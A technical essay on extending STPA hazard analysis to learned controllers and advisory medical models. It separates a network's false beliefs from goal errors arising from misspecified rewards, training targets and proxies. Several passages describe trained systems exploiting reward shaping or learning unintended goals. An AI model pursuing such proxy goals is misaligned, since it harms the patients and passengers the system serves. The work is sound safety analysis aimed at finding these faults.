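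Thomas recommends changing the design to remove such conflicts where possible, and otherwise deciding openly which hazard to accept. With a learned controller, the relative sizes of the penalties can determine which hazard is accepted without anyone noticing. The conflict rows are therefore a good place to look for goal errors. For each one, an analyst can compute which action yields more reward and ask whether the designers would have chosen it.

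Thomas's formal scheme includes goals. He adds a function FP, which is true when a command is needed to achieve one of the system's intended functions, such as letting passengers off at a platform. He then checks that no command is both needed for an intended function and hazardous in the same context. This check can catch a bad goal that designers wrote down, but not one that a network acquired in training, because that goal isn't on the list of functions.

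### Trained controllers in aircraft and cars

Before the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron flew an aircraft with a trained controller, it had to consider what information the controller would need. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an analysis done before a July 2023 flight test of an XQ-58A, an uncrewed aircraft in the largest US military size class. Bowers and Thomas call it the first flight test in which machine-learning agents flew an aircraft of that class. The agents were trained with deep reinforcement learning and choose actions based on three groups of inputs: the aircraft's own state, safety limits and external entities.

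An analyst could turn these groups into process-model variables and check each for the usual flaws, such as a stale estimate of the aircraft's state or another aircraft missing from the external entities. The safety limits are different because they specify how the agent should behave. An agent that flew too low because its altitude limit was outdated would be making a belief error. But an agent given the correct limit as an input could still cross it if the reward for completing the mission outweighed the penalty for crossing.

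Control also passed between a human, a conventional autopilot and the AI software during a flight, according to MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*. Which of them is in control is therefore another variable, and both sides of a handoff need to have its correct value. Leveson and Thomas call this variable the supervisory mode and include it in their model of an automated controller.

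A controller's beliefs are easier to name when perception is a separate component. In *Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off in VTOL Aircraft* (2025), Banik, Kim and colleagues analyze drones that land with the help of a printed marker. Their control structure includes a vision system that identifies the marker and a controller that flies the drone. An analyst can ask what happens if the vision system misses the marker or gets its position wrong, without knowing how the flight controller represents anything.

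Another option is to put the explicit process model in a monitor beside the network, such as the run time assurance program that Hobbs and colleagues studied. Engineers can then examine how the monitor's estimate of the aircraft's state might be wrong, but they won't learn from this why the network issued an unsafe command.

Car makers classify hazards that arise when nothing has failed under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *STPA for the concept of safety in use analysis* addresses similar hazards in automated driving, where interactions with people and other vehicles can create unforeseen situations that make a function's specified behavior hazardous. It notes that engineers still search for these situations mostly by brainstorming. The category includes both kinds of error, since a car may misread an unusual truck, or read it correctly but give too much weight to making progress,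 without having a fault. An analyst who records a limitation of the intended function therefore still has to specify which kind of error occurred.

### The question engineers ask about drivers

STPA analysts had already dealt with human controllers, whose decisions nobody had specified. Researchers at General Motors and MIT worked on an extension of STPA called Engineering for Humans, which *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates on a car that parks itself. According to MIT's publication list, Thomas developed the extended model of the human controller from his 2013 work, and Megan France evaluated it on the parking system. France's master's thesis, *Engineering for Humans* (2017), presents the method as a way to understand why unsafe behavior may seem appropriate to the person at the time.

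In the parking example, the unsafe control action is that the driver does not brake when the computer is parking the car and fails to react to an obstacle. The analysts list three things the driver needs to know: whether the parking system is on, whether it is reacting properly, and whether an obstacle is in the way. They then look for false beliefs the driver could hold. For example, the driver may not notice that the system has switched itself off, or may see an obstacle without realizing that the car will hit it. The analysts also distinguish a driver who believes there is no pedestrian from one who knows they are unsure, since a driver in doubt may look again.

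Green and colleagues then go beyond an ordinary process-model analysis by supposing that all three beliefs are correct. The driver knows that the system is on, that it has not reacted and that an obstacle is in the way, but still does not brake. They suggest that the driver may not know that the brake works during automatic parking, may decide to turn the system off instead, or may still be waiting for it to act. Their final prompt is to "consider other driver goals".

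None of the three worked answers is clearly a goal error. Not knowing that the brake works is a false belief missing from the original list, and a driver who waits may expect the computer to react in time. Switching the system off could be a reasonable choice that takes too long. A driver who sees the danger but delays braking to find out how good the system is would be making a goal error. An analyst using the prompt would be led to such a case, although the slides give no example.

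The same study shows that counting unsafe control actions reveals little about a controller's beliefs. It compared four versions of the parking system. The computer had 5 unsafe control actions when it only steered, 13 when it also braked, and 28 when it also shifted gears and accelerated. In the most automated version, the computer also took over detecting and responding to objects, but the same 28 unsafe control actions remained, probably because its commands had not changed. However, it now had to know about obstacles that the driver had previously watched for, which creates many new ways for the same commands to go wrong.

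The extension also suits cases where several controllers share a task. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) apply it to how pilots control pitch in scenarios from the crash of Air France flight 447. Leveson and Thomas describe how the autopilot switched off after a pressure probe iced over, and the flight-control system entered a mode without stall protection. Analysts therefore have to consider what the crew understood about both the automation and the aircraft.

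### Asking it of a trained network

Several authors had already extended the human-controller analysis to machines. In *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, Thornberry (2014) wrote that his method "applies equally as well to an automated controller". Thomas (2018) labeled one diagram, which showed beliefs and a control algorithm, as applicable to both humans and computers. By 2024, his four classes of scenario had made asking why a controller would make a decision part of analyzing any controller. Thomas names two 2019 projects on autonomous vehicles among those that used the new approach.

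These three works address controllers in general rather than trained networks. Leveson and Thomas say that engineers can check an automated controller's algorithm to make sure it doesn't wrongly assume its commands took effect, but that this error is harder to rule out in human thinking. A trained network resembles a human operator in this respect because engineers can't read its algorithm that way, so an analyst has as much reason to question its decisions as a driver's.

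Suppose the network in the invented car fails to brake for a crossing pedestrian, and the analyst assumes it registered everything correctly. The prompts for drivers then need only small changes. If braking rarely helped in the training scenarios, the network may never have learned that it works. It may have learned to swerve instead, which is dangerous when there is no room. If an emergency system stepped in during training and the reward did not penalize this, the network may leave the braking to that system, much as a driver waits for the parking computer. If the reward favored a short journey or a smooth ride, the network may have learned to put these ahead of keeping its distance. An analyst who considered only false beliefs about the road would miss all four explanations, although only the last is clearly a goal error.

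### Whether a network has beliefs at all

One objection is that the analyst's variables, such as pedestrians and predicted paths, may not correspond to anything in the network, which may respond to patterns that don't fit those categories. Saying "the network believed the path was clear" would then describe the network's behavior in the analyst's terms without identifying what caused it.

One reply is that the variables are requirements on behavior and don't describe the network's interior. Much of Thomas's formal work supports this. His contexts describe the true state of the world, and R specifies which command the controller must give in each one. He says that the hazardous control actions he finds for the train doors apply whether a person or a program controls them. Even his rule about the contents of the process model can be restated purely in terms of behavior, as a requirement that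 the controller's inputs differ between any two contexts that require different commands. An engineer can test that by examining the sensors.

The reply works well for finding unsafe control actions and deciding what feedback a controller needs, but less well for explaining why the controller acted unsafely. If "believes the path is clear" means only "acts as it should when the path is clear", every failure to brake is a false belief by definition, and the analysis can't identify errors in the controller's goals. The network that weighed two collisions equally and drove into the pedestrian, for example, would count as mistaken about the pedestrian.

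To keep the distinction, an analyst needs evidence from more than one situation, and the context table supplies useful pairs. Suppose engineers show the network the same pedestrian twice, with the vehicle behind far away in one run and close in the other. If the network brakes only in the first run, it can evidently detect the pedestrian and is probably trading off the risk of hitting them against the risk of being hit from behind. If it brakes in neither run, the test is inconclusive, but its other actions may help. For example, if the car swerves around the pedestrian without braking, the network has probably detected them.

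In these tests, a belief is something that affects several decisions consistently. This is a stronger claim than the behavioral reply makes, but it doesn't require a labeled variable inside the network. The results can still be misleading, since a second vehicle in view might confuse the network's perception instead of changing its priorities. Engineers can reduce that doubt by varying the vehicle's color, position and distance.

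Variables that nobody listed are a harder problem. Thomas acknowledges that his approach depends on the analyst's ability to identify the relevant ones. His tables also mark some variables as "doesn't matter" in certain contexts. For example, if the train is moving and there is no emergency, its position along the platform is irrelevant to whether the doors may open. In hand-written software, engineers can leave position out of that decision. A network may have learned to use it anyway, or to use something absent from the table, such as the time of day. For a learned controller, somebody therefore has to test each "doesn't matter" entry by changing the variable and checking whether the command changes.

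## Modeling the training process as a controller of the model

An analyst may discover that a trained driving network gives a rear collision the same weight as hitting a pedestrian. A control structure that includes only the moving car doesn't show where that weighting came from. People wrote the reward function, chose the training scenarios and decided that the results were good enough. An analyst can add these people to the diagram as controllers, with the model as their controlled process. Their decisions then become control actions, and the search for unsafe control actions covers them too.

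In such a diagram, the developers select data, design the reward, adjust the training algorithm's settings, evaluate the model and release it. They receive feedback from training results, tests and reports from operation. This loop takes weeks or months, while the model's loop below it may run many times a second.

In the invented example, the aircraft brake learned to put a gentle stop ahead of a short one. When the diagram contained only the aircraft, this goal error could appear only as a cause in a loss scenario. With the developers included, the analyst can write an unsafe control action one level up: the developers provide a reward function that gives cabin comfort too much weight when the aircraft will also land on short runways. This statement has a source, an action and a context that is true, and the action leads to the hazard of too little deceleration after landing.

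The analyst then has to explain why the developers would do this. They may have believed that the aircraft would use only long runways, which is a belief error. Or they may have known about the short runways and put comfort first, which is a goal error of their own. A belief error in the developers can therefore cause a goal error in the brake. One remedy is to give the developers better information, which an analysis of the brake alone is unlikely to suggest.

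### DeepSTPA and the emergency brake

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi and colleagues found that only two of the 31 papers they surveyed modeled development. They demonstrated their own extension, DeepSTPA, on a car's automatic emergency brake. Their baseline, a minimal control loop with sensors, a controller and actuators, comes from an earlier comparison of hazard analysis methods by Sun, Li and Zio.

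The learned version of the brake uses a deep Q-network that another group developed for autonomous braking. For each action a available in a situation s, the network estimates Q(s, a), the expected future reward from taking that action. It normally selects the action with the highest estimate.

DeepSTPA adds two sets of loops to the baseline. The first follows the network through its development:

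| Stage | What the developers decide or do |
|---|---|
| Environment preparation | Design the reward function and the simulated driving scenarios |
| Model training | Choose the network's architecture, how much it explores, and how it stores past experience for reuse |
| Evaluation | Plan and run tests, in simulation or in real environments |
| Deployment | Install the trained model in the braking system |

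Arrows link the stages, so an analyst who finds a problem in operation can trace it back to a decision in development. The second set of loops shows the network's hidden layers, which extract features from the input, and its output layer, which selects the signal for the actuator.

Qi and colleagues present five unsafe control actions (UCAs). The first two occur during development. UCA-1 is "incomplete reward function design" and UCA-2 is a wrong setting of the training algorithm. In UCA-3, which occurs during operation and is the only one apparent from the operational loop, the braking component does not provide the correct signal. The last two occur inside the network. In UCA-4, a layer scans its input too coarsely and misses information, and in UCA-5, the highest estimated Q value differs from the true maximum.

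DeepSTPA therefore includes the reward function in its analysis. Qi and colleagues explain that developers use it to communicate the mission's goals, for example by penalizing collisions, and may neglect secondary goals. They trace the effects of this omission from a poorly performing model to wrong braking signals, and finally to damage to the vehicle or its surroundings, or to injury.

"Poor performance" is an awkward description, because a network can score very well on an incomplete reward. UCA-1 also lacks the context required by the format that Qi and colleagues describe. A fuller version might read, "The developers provide a reward function with no penalty for needless hard braking when the car will drive in dense traffic." A reviewer could check that version against the reward function, whereas a reviewer who reads only "incomplete" has to guess what is missing.

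### What the braking scenarios blame

DeepSTPA's worked loss scenarios all concern UCA-5, the error in the Q values. Qi and colleagues list four possible causes: the network generalizes poorly, it has to trade off exploring against using what it has already learned, it needs too many training samples, or it receives rewards too rarely. The last cause is a problem with the reward, which gives the network too little to learn from. A single penalty at the moment of collision could have this problem even if it reflected exactly what the designers want.

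For such sparse rewards, they recommend reward shaping, which means adding further rewards to guide the network during training. This can cause a goal error. If the developers added a small bonus for every moment spent braking near an obstacle, the car could learn to creep toward parked vehicles to collect it. Reward shaping is another decision about the reward, so an analyst would have to examine it for unsafe control actions as well.

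The UCA-5 analysis also misses flaws in the reward function, because the reward function defines the true Q values. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and, under a sound reward function, the true Q values are 8 for braking and 2 for coasting. A network that estimates 5 for braking and 6 for coasting will coast. UCA-5 covers this error, and more accurate estimates would fix it. Now suppose the reward function ignores pedestrians, so that the true values are 8 for braking and 9 for coasting. A network with perfect estimates will also coast, but UCA-5 does not cover this error because the estimated and true values match.

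Qi and colleagues identify a bad reward as an unsafe control action but don't write a loss scenario for it. They attribute it to human error by the developers, but they don't explore why developers might make this error or work through a situation in which the brake would act on the bad reward.

### The comparison with the baseline

Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA on six attributes. They rated ordinary STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively". DeepSTPA also covered causes in the machine-learning model and extended the analysis from operation to development. But they rated DeepSTPA as high in difficulty and in time and cost, and ordinary STPA as low in both.

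DeepSTPA's developers rated their own method. They reused the published baseline instead of having analysts apply ordinary STPA to the new learned brake, and they do not report how many additional hazards they found. They call the result unsurprising because a diagram with more control actions yields more unsafe control actions. That is a fair point, but it makes the comparison weak evidence that DeepSTPA finds the hazards that matter most.

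The claim that ordinary STPA misses the two development errors is true for the baseline diagram. But an analyst can include developers' work in the system boundary without needing a new method.

### Reward design in three PHASE case studies

Rismani and colleagues modeled the training process as a controller in the case studies behind PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), their guideline for applying STPA to AI. They kept the four standard steps and chose three system boundaries for each of three systems, which gave nine control diagrams. Some boundaries cover development and others cover use. The table shows the parts of the study most relevant to training and integration.

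| System | Boundary | Main controllers | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression to predict late-onset sepsis in preterm infants | Data collection and processing | Data collection team, hospital database manager, data processing team | 9 |
| The same | Model development and evaluation | Data scientist or development team | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning to set insulin doses | Operation in an artificial pancreas | Learned agent, insulin pump, glucose monitor | 17 |
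| The same | Design of the model | Developer, advised by a doctor | No total given |
| Text-to-image generation | Data processing | Responsible machine-learning team, product team, automated filter | 22 |
| The same | Integration into a public demo | The same two teams, two filters and the image model | 16 |

The insulin study contains the clearest goal error. In the design diagram, the developer specifies the reward function, builds the training environment, tunes the agent, chooses its inputs and decides when to evaluate it. The hazards are doses larger or smaller than the simulated patient needs. In one loss scenario, the reward function favors short-term drops in glucose over long-term health. An agent trained this way could correctly read the patient's glucose and predict the effect of a dose, yet still give too much insulin.

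Rismani and colleagues trace many of the design scenarios to missing clinical feedback, biased assumptions about patients and insufficient validation. The team could act on these causes, for example by having the doctor review the reward function before training.

The same fault appears in the operating diagram in much less detail. There, "improper design of the reward function" is one of seven general scenarios, along with a faulty glucose monitor and a damaged pump. The analysts described what a bad reward might favor only in the design diagram. The contrast is suggestive because the same people studied the same system, but it isn't a controlled test. They worked with two reinforcement-learning experts and probably knew to look for bad rewards before drawing either diagram.

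The sepsis model has no reward function, but its developers still chose what to optimize. In one scenario, the tuning procedure prioritizes overall accuracy over clinically meaningful trade-offs, and the resulting model is poor at early detection or treats some groups of patients unfairly. For example, if 50 of 1,000 infants develop sepsis, a model that never raises an alarm classifies 950 infants correctly, an accuracy of 95%. A model that catches 40 of the 50 cases but raises 80 false alarms classifies 910 correctly, an accuracy of 91%. Tuning for accuracy would select the first model, even though it detects no cases.

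This fault lies in the selection criterion, so reading the regression's coefficients would not reveal it. The development diagram is therefore useful even for a transparent model.

The data-processing diagram also showed that the team could select clinical variables that exist only because a physician already suspects sepsis. A model trained on these variables might score well by detecting the physician's suspicion, although it is meant to warn the physician before that suspicion arises.

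In the text-to-image study, the scenarios for data processing and integration concern late requirements, an overloaded review team and filter thresholds carried over from other uses. None of these is a fault in the objective the image model learned. The diagrams include developers, but neither boundary covers the training of the image model. To examine an objective, an analyst has to include the decision that set it, not just the people who work on the product.

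### Where PHASE puts the goal

Rismani and colleagues adapt STPA by using published lists of algorithmic harms to identify losses that hazard analyses have traditionally left out, such as losses of privacy, creativity and diversity. They also group unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and coordination failures. The second group gives analysts a reason to consider badly chosen rewards, which are poor design decisions.

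The guideline is less helpful about the trained model's goal. Its process model includes a "goal condition", which covers a controller's objective and constraints. An analyst who follows the guideline could therefore record an error in the controller's goal as a flaw in the process model, where errors in its beliefs belong. Elsewhere, Rismani and colleagues describe the agent's reward model as its control algorithm. This description assumes that the agent learned exactly what the reward favored.

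It would be clearer to list the reward function among the developers' control actions and use "control algorithm" only for what the agent learned. The analyst could then compare the two.

### Tuning criteria in a text-analysis system

*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) gives a concrete example of this separation. The paper, from the Aerospace Corporation, a US nonprofit that advises government space programs, analyzes software that searches managers' weekly reports for risks that affect several customers. One language model identifies negative passages. Another compares reports and flags possible shared risks for human review when their similarity score is at least 65%.

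In one of the 13 control structures identified, the model developer controls the tuning of the model that identifies negative passages. The control action is the set of tuning criteria, and the feedback is the training results. The developer's control algorithm contains the required rate of false alarms, and the process model contains the rate achieved. An analyst can therefore ask separately whether the developer required the wrong rate or was mistaken about the rate the model had achieved.

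Crombie and Byrne ask the same questions of every structure, including whether its control algorithm is inadequate. For the tuning structure, this means asking whether the developer set a poor target. A low false-alarm rate can be a poor target, because a model that never flags anything has no false alarms. Crombie and Byrne cover missed risks with separate requirements on detection. An analyst who examined each requirement alone could still overlook the trade-off between them, so analysts need to consider the two tuning targets together.

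The analysis produced 69 loss scenarios involving unsafe control actions, 86 other scenarios and more than 100 proposed mitigations. Crombie and Byrne highlight careful requirements for model tuning as one of the broader lessons. Their second case study, of a neural network that finds faint targets in infrared images, focused more on technical faults in the architecture than on development. The same analysts may therefore include the training process in one study and give it little attention in another.

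### When somebody else trained the model

The developers in the Aerospace diagram did not choose everything their models learned. They adapted an open-source model to identify negative passages, and their similarity model learned without labeled examples, guided by built-in metrics. A diagram that showed only the organization's own tuning would leave out any goal or bias that came with these models.

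This limitation is greater for applications built on a commercial language model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) studies an assistant that uses ChatGPT to recommend outdoor trails. The assistant's developers write the instructions and connect it to a source of trail data, but they do not train the model. Hong and colleagues treat the model as an unreliable component and use STPA to design controllers around it, such as user feedback, monitoring and alerts.

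The control action they analyze in detail is a data scientist changing the model version or its instructions. One unsafe action is upgrading without thorough analysis, which could happen because the data scientist relies too heavily on improvements in the new version. Another is acting too late, perhaps because the data scientist has too much information or poor tools. These scenarios explain the decisions of the people responsible for the model but do not cover what the new version might have learned to pursue.

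An analyst could use the diagram to ask that question. One listed hazard is that the assistant recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in hazardous conditions. Suppose a new version had learned to satisfy a user's request even when the trail was unsafe. The upgrade would introduce a goal error, and the data scientist could reject that version, change the instructions or add a check on trail conditions. None of these would correct the training, because an organization outside the diagram controls it. The analyst could add that organization as a higher controller, but might know little about its objectives or data.

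### Controllers that change while they operate

The studies so far treat training as mostly happening before use. A system that continues to adapt needs a diagram in which one control loop changes another during operation. Diemert and Weber (2023) provide one in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*. In it, a managed system does the work, while a managing system monitors it, analyzes possible changes, plans one and carries it out.

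The parts of the managing system share a store of knowledge, which Diemert and Weber treat as a process model. It can contain models of the managed system, the environment and the system's goals, along with working models for tasks such as prediction. A higher controller can change the goals. Like PHASE, this approach puts goals among a controller's beliefs, but it labels them separately so that an analyst can examine them.

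Diemert and Weber match the analysis to four types of adaptation:

- Type 0 does not affect a safety-critical function.
- Type I selects from options that engineers have shown to be safe in all operating conditions.
- Type II selects from known options that are safe only under certain conditions.
- Type III has no set of options that engineers could show to be safe in advance, so the system must assess them while it runs.

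For Type III, analysts must consider whether the goals are outdated or in conflict. A car that retrained its driving policy on the road would probably be Type III, since nobody could examine every future policy beforehand.

One example is a wireless sensor network that reports incidents to security personnel. Interference prevents some devices from transmitting, but the planner produces no plan because no configuration satisfies all of its conflicting goals. The network stays as it was, and the personnel never learn of an incident.

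Diemert and Weber do not present their example systems as trained models. Their planner has an explicit set of goals and stops because those goals conflict, whereas a network trained on conflicting rewards will usually still choose an action. Analysts can apply the question about outdated or conflicting goals to both systems, but for the trained network they have to look for the conflict in the reward function and in the network's behavior.

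### How large the analysis becomes

Adding developers and adaptation loops gives analysts more to examine, and the studies report this in different ways:

| Study | Reported size or effort |
|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Nine control diagrams; 10 to 12 hours of the lead analyst's time for each text-to-image boundary |
| Crombie and Byrne | 13 control structures and 155 loss scenarios |
| Hong and colleagues | 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, merged into 50 |
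| Diemert and Weber | From 8 unsafe control actions for a water heater to 45 for an underwater vehicle |

The figures aren't comparable, because the studies define their systems differently and count different things. The trail assistant's long list, for instance, came mostly from including indirect stakeholders and minor losses, not from modeling training. Even so, 10 to 12 hours for one boundary is modest for a medical device or a vehicle, but harder to justify for an application that a small team changes every week.

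Hong and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to generate much of their analysis. Analyzing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars, but people still had to supervise the merging of hazards and decide which ones deserved attention. Hong and colleagues designed controllers for only three of the 50 hazards, and they warn that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable.

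A team that cares mainly about goal errors can leave most of the network's layers out of the analysis. It needs to include the decisions that set an objective, such as the reward, training labels, tuning criteria and instructions, and the feedback that could reveal errors in those decisions. In DeepSTPA, the layer-level analysis adds much of the technical detail, but the unsafe reward appears in the lifecycle loops.

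### A sound reward and an unsound policy

Developers can choose a good reward and still get a policy that pursues something else. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem when they note that developers control the architecture and the training data but not what the model learns. They present this as a limit on drawing a system boundary around the model. An analyst can also treat it as a source of loss scenarios by applying Thomas's four classes to the training loop. None of the studies above does this, but the invented aircraft brake shows how it would work:

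| Class | Scenario in the training of the brake |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behavior | Tests show that the brake stops too late on short runways, and the developers keep a reward that overvalues comfort |
| 2. Unsafe feedback path | The brake stops too late on short runways, but the developers test it only on long ones, so they keep the reward |
| 3. Unsafe control path | The developers specify a sound reward, but a programming error makes training use a different one |
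| 4. Unsafe process behavior | Training uses the sound reward, but the brake learns to put comfort first anyway |

An analyst who looks only for badly chosen rewards will find the first two and may miss the others. Engineers can detect the programming error by comparing the specified reward with the code. The Class 4 scenario is harder to detect because the reward, the code and the training scores may all look right. It could happen if every training runway were long, because a gentle stop would then earn the best score even under a sound reward.

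Crombie and Byrne's checklist comes close to this case because it includes whether the controlled process carries out a control action improperly. In their tuning loop, checking this would reveal a model that misses its required false-alarm rate, since the developer measures that rate, but not a model that meets the target for the wrong reason. DeepSTPA's scenario of poor generalization could also cover the brake. Qi and colleagues recommend more varied training data for that scenario, which would help with the brake only if the added data included runways too short for a gentle stop.

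## Clinical tools in which a model advises a human

The trained brake and the driving network act directly on a vehicle. Many clinical models only give advice, such as a risk estimate or a suggested diagnosis, and a clinician decides what to do. STPA has no separate category for advice, so an analyst has to draw it as a control action, as feedback, or as something inside a controller.

An advisory model acts only by giving advice, so its goal depends on its training target, the measure used to score that advice in training. The outcomes that matter most to patients, such as long-term health, are often slow to appear or hard to record, so developers often use a proxy, a more convenient measurement that usually correlates with the outcome. Typical proxies are past prescriptions and short-term readings. A model can predict its proxy accurately and still give unsafe advice, and goal errors in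 advisory tools usually take this form.

### Three ways to draw an adviser

Suppose a model estimates premature infants' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and raises an alarm when the estimate is high. One infant has sepsis, but the model raises no alarm and the physician does not order a blood test.

An analyst who draws the model as a controller treats the alarm as a control action and the missing alarm as an unsafe control action by the model. The cause could be in the model's process model, perhaps because its heart-rate data were out of date, or in its control algorithm, which includes what the model learned to flag in training.

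If the analyst draws the model as a sensor, the alarm is feedback and the unsafe control action belongs to the physician, who believed the infant was well because there was no alarm. The analyst will ask whether the alarm was accurate and timely, but people don't usually ask what objective a sensor has. Unlike a thermometer, which is either right or wrong about the temperature, a trained model can be right about something other than what the physician takes its output to mean.

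The analyst can also treat the model and the clinician as a single controller. The guideline by Rismani and colleagues allows for a controller that combines human and automatic decision-making. This might suit a hospital where the protocol calls for a blood test whenever the model's score passes a threshold. But the diagram then can't show the model and the clinician disagreeing, and a disagreement may be the best warning that one of them is wrong.

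| The model is drawn as | The missing alarm is | Process model examined | Where a wrong training target would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controller | An unsafe control action by the model | The model's, then the physician's | The model's control algorithm |
| A sensor | Inadequate feedback | The physician's | An inaccurate reading, if anywhere |
| Part of the clinician's decision | A flaw inside the joint controller | One shared by model and physician | The joint decision rule |

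### The same alarm as feedback and as a command

Rismani and colleagues studied a Dutch warning system for late-onset sepsis, which begins after an infant's first week of life, and diagrammed its alarm in two ways. If physicians may ignore the alarm, they are at the top of the diagram and receive it as feedback. If the hospital requires them to use it, the alarm system is above them and the alarm is a control action. The system then ran only in the background for research, so the team based both diagrams on simulated clinical use.

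They found 12 unsafe control actions across three relationships. The physician can fail to order a blood culture or order it at the wrong time, and can make similar errors in diagnosis and treatment. The alarm system can miss a high risk, raise a false or late alarm, or raise so many that physicians stop responding. The alarm system's errors count as control actions only in the diagram with the mandatory alarm.

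An analyst would find a late alarm in either diagram. But when the diagram treats the alarm as feedback, the analyst can more easily miss why the model gave no alarm, because only a controller has a control algorithm to examine.

Drawing the alarm as feedback does have the advantage of directing attention to what physicians infer from silence. In one of the team's scenarios, a physician assumes that the risk is low because no alerts have appeared. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 infants, the model that caught 40 of the 50 sepsis cases gave no alarm for 880 infants, 10 of whom had sepsis. Physicians who knew this would keep looking for other signs rather than take silence as an all-clear and miss all 10.

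Drawing the model as a sensor also helps explain why the team worried about training data that reflect physicians' suspicions. Feedback is useful because it can correct a controller's beliefs. If the model's score rises mainly when a physician already suspects sepsis, the physician's belief is confirmed whether or not the alarm sounds.

Rismani and colleagues questioned what the model learned to predict, but mainly in their diagrams of data processing and development. In the diagram of clinical use, the closest scenario is an algorithm that predicts too much risk, which concerns the accuracy of the output. They point out that the alarm model could perform acceptably in an audit of the model alone even though clinicians overtrust or misread it. Developers may also have chosen the wrong prediction target for an alarm that clinicians understand perfectly well.

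### Trust in a skin-lesion classifier

In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) model both the clinician and the diagnosis system as controllers. The system provides a diagnosis, and a module within it provides explanations. The clinician can ask for clarification, checks the diagnosis and makes the final decision. From these five control actions, the team derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios, which they turned into six design guidelines.

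The analysis is strongest on the clinician's process model. In one scenario, an explanation is technically correct but doesn't match how the clinician thinks about the disease, so the clinician misreads it. Other unsafe control actions include accepting a diagnosis without checking it and disregarding the system altogether. The guidelines therefore recommend clear explanations and prompts that make clinicians reflect before they agree.

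Although the diagnosis system is a controller in this diagram, the team deliberately leave data quality and algorithmic failures out of scope. They consider wrong or misleading diagnoses, but not whether the developers trained the system on the right target. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) similarly excludes failures in the machine-learning lifecycle. These limits are reasonable for studies of interfaces or security, but they mean that a study can model a system as a controller without examining its goal.

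Hagiwara and colleagues word their hazards in a way that narrows the search further. One hazard is that the clinician relies too heavily on the system. Under the Handbook's rules, this is a cause, like "operator is distracted", and the hazard would be a state such as a patient with melanoma going untreated. Another of their constraints requires the clinician's understanding to align with the system's outputs, so a clinician who satisfies it will share the system's error if the system has learned the wrong target.

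The team also tested whether disagreement between explanation methods could warn clinicians about doubtful diagnoses. They used AlexNet, a standard image classifier, on 40 test images of moles and melanomas. Two methods highlighted the parts of each image that mattered most to the diagnosis. The team measured their overlap by dividing the area both methods highlighted by the area at least one highlighted. The average was 0.13, where 1 is perfect overlap. Two other methods, which rated the importance of visual concepts, agreed more closely, with an average similarity of 0.70.

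The team treats a score of 0.4 or below as low agreement. In their example, the system is highly confident that an unusual mole is melanoma, but the image-highlighting methods score only 0.363 for agreement, so the clinician takes a second look. But 0.363 is far above the average of 0.13, and with the reported variance of 0.01, the large majority of the images must score below 0.4. A warning at that threshold would appear for most patients, so clinicians would probably learn to ignore it, as they do when sepsis alarms are too frequent. The team has not yet tested the interface with clinicians.

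Even a better threshold would not reveal that a model was trained to predict the wrong target. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that several methods can agree while all reflecting the same incorrect or biased behavior. If developers trained a classifier to predict which moles dermatologists had removed in the past, every method might highlight the same dark, irregular border because that had caught the dermatologists' attention. The agreement would provide no information about melanomas that dermatologists had tended to overlook.

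### What an opioid risk score predicts

*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) presents the clearest challenge to a training target. Its health case is a risk score for prescription drug monitoring programs, which US states run to curb addiction, misuse and overdose deaths. Physicians and pharmacists see the score when they write or fill prescriptions for certain controlled drugs. In an informal search, the team found that 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) used a machine-learning score as a major part of their program. Five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses required their pharmacists to use one.

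The team of five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert merged about 30 losses into five groups. They listed 11 hazards, including too much or too little prescribing, physicians abandoning patients, and patients giving up on the medical system. They analyzed two of the seven main control loops in detail. One covers patient care, where the score is a control action. The other covers decisions about the problem and the data, where developers' control actions include defining the objective function, the quantity that training optimizes.

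The programs aim to reduce opioid addiction and prevent overdoses, but the team conclude that the score targets drug diversion, which includes illegal distribution and use for purposes the prescriber did not intend. This proxy makes sense only if less diversion leads to fewer deaths. The team argue that deaths could rise instead, because patients who are refused treatment may turn to more dangerous illegal drugs. They note that diversion and opioid prescribing fell markedly as states adopted the programs, while overdose deaths rose.

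That trend doesn't show that the score caused any deaths, since the illegal drug supply and much else could have changed over the same years. The score's target is also somewhat uncertain, because the team had no access to a real scoring system and inferred its design from manuals, training documents and earlier research. The state manuals they quote describe key variables as "predictive of unintentional overdose death", which suggests a target much closer to the programs' purpose.

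To choose a treatment, a physician needs a prediction of how each option would change the patient's risk of overdose death. A score that predicts overdose deaths does not provide this, even if it is accurate. For example, a patient may be at high risk because of severe pain and a long history of opioid use, and withdrawing the prescription could increase that risk. An analyst can find this problem by examining the physician's process model and asking what the physician takes a high score to mean.

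Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already identified the mismatch, but argue that STPA revealed it in the first steps, whereas earlier work had needed substantial research. This is plausible, because listing patient deaths as a loss naturally leads an analyst to ask whether the score reduces them. But the team had read the earlier research, so their analysis isn't a fair test of whether STPA would have found the problem without it.

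The team's table of unsafe control actions is less helpful than their discussion. It links defining the objective function to every hazard except a leaked score, but doesn't say what kind of objective would be unsafe or in what context. The entry for choosing the dataset lists the same hazards. A developer would have to read the discussion to learn that diversion is a doubtful stand-in for overdose.

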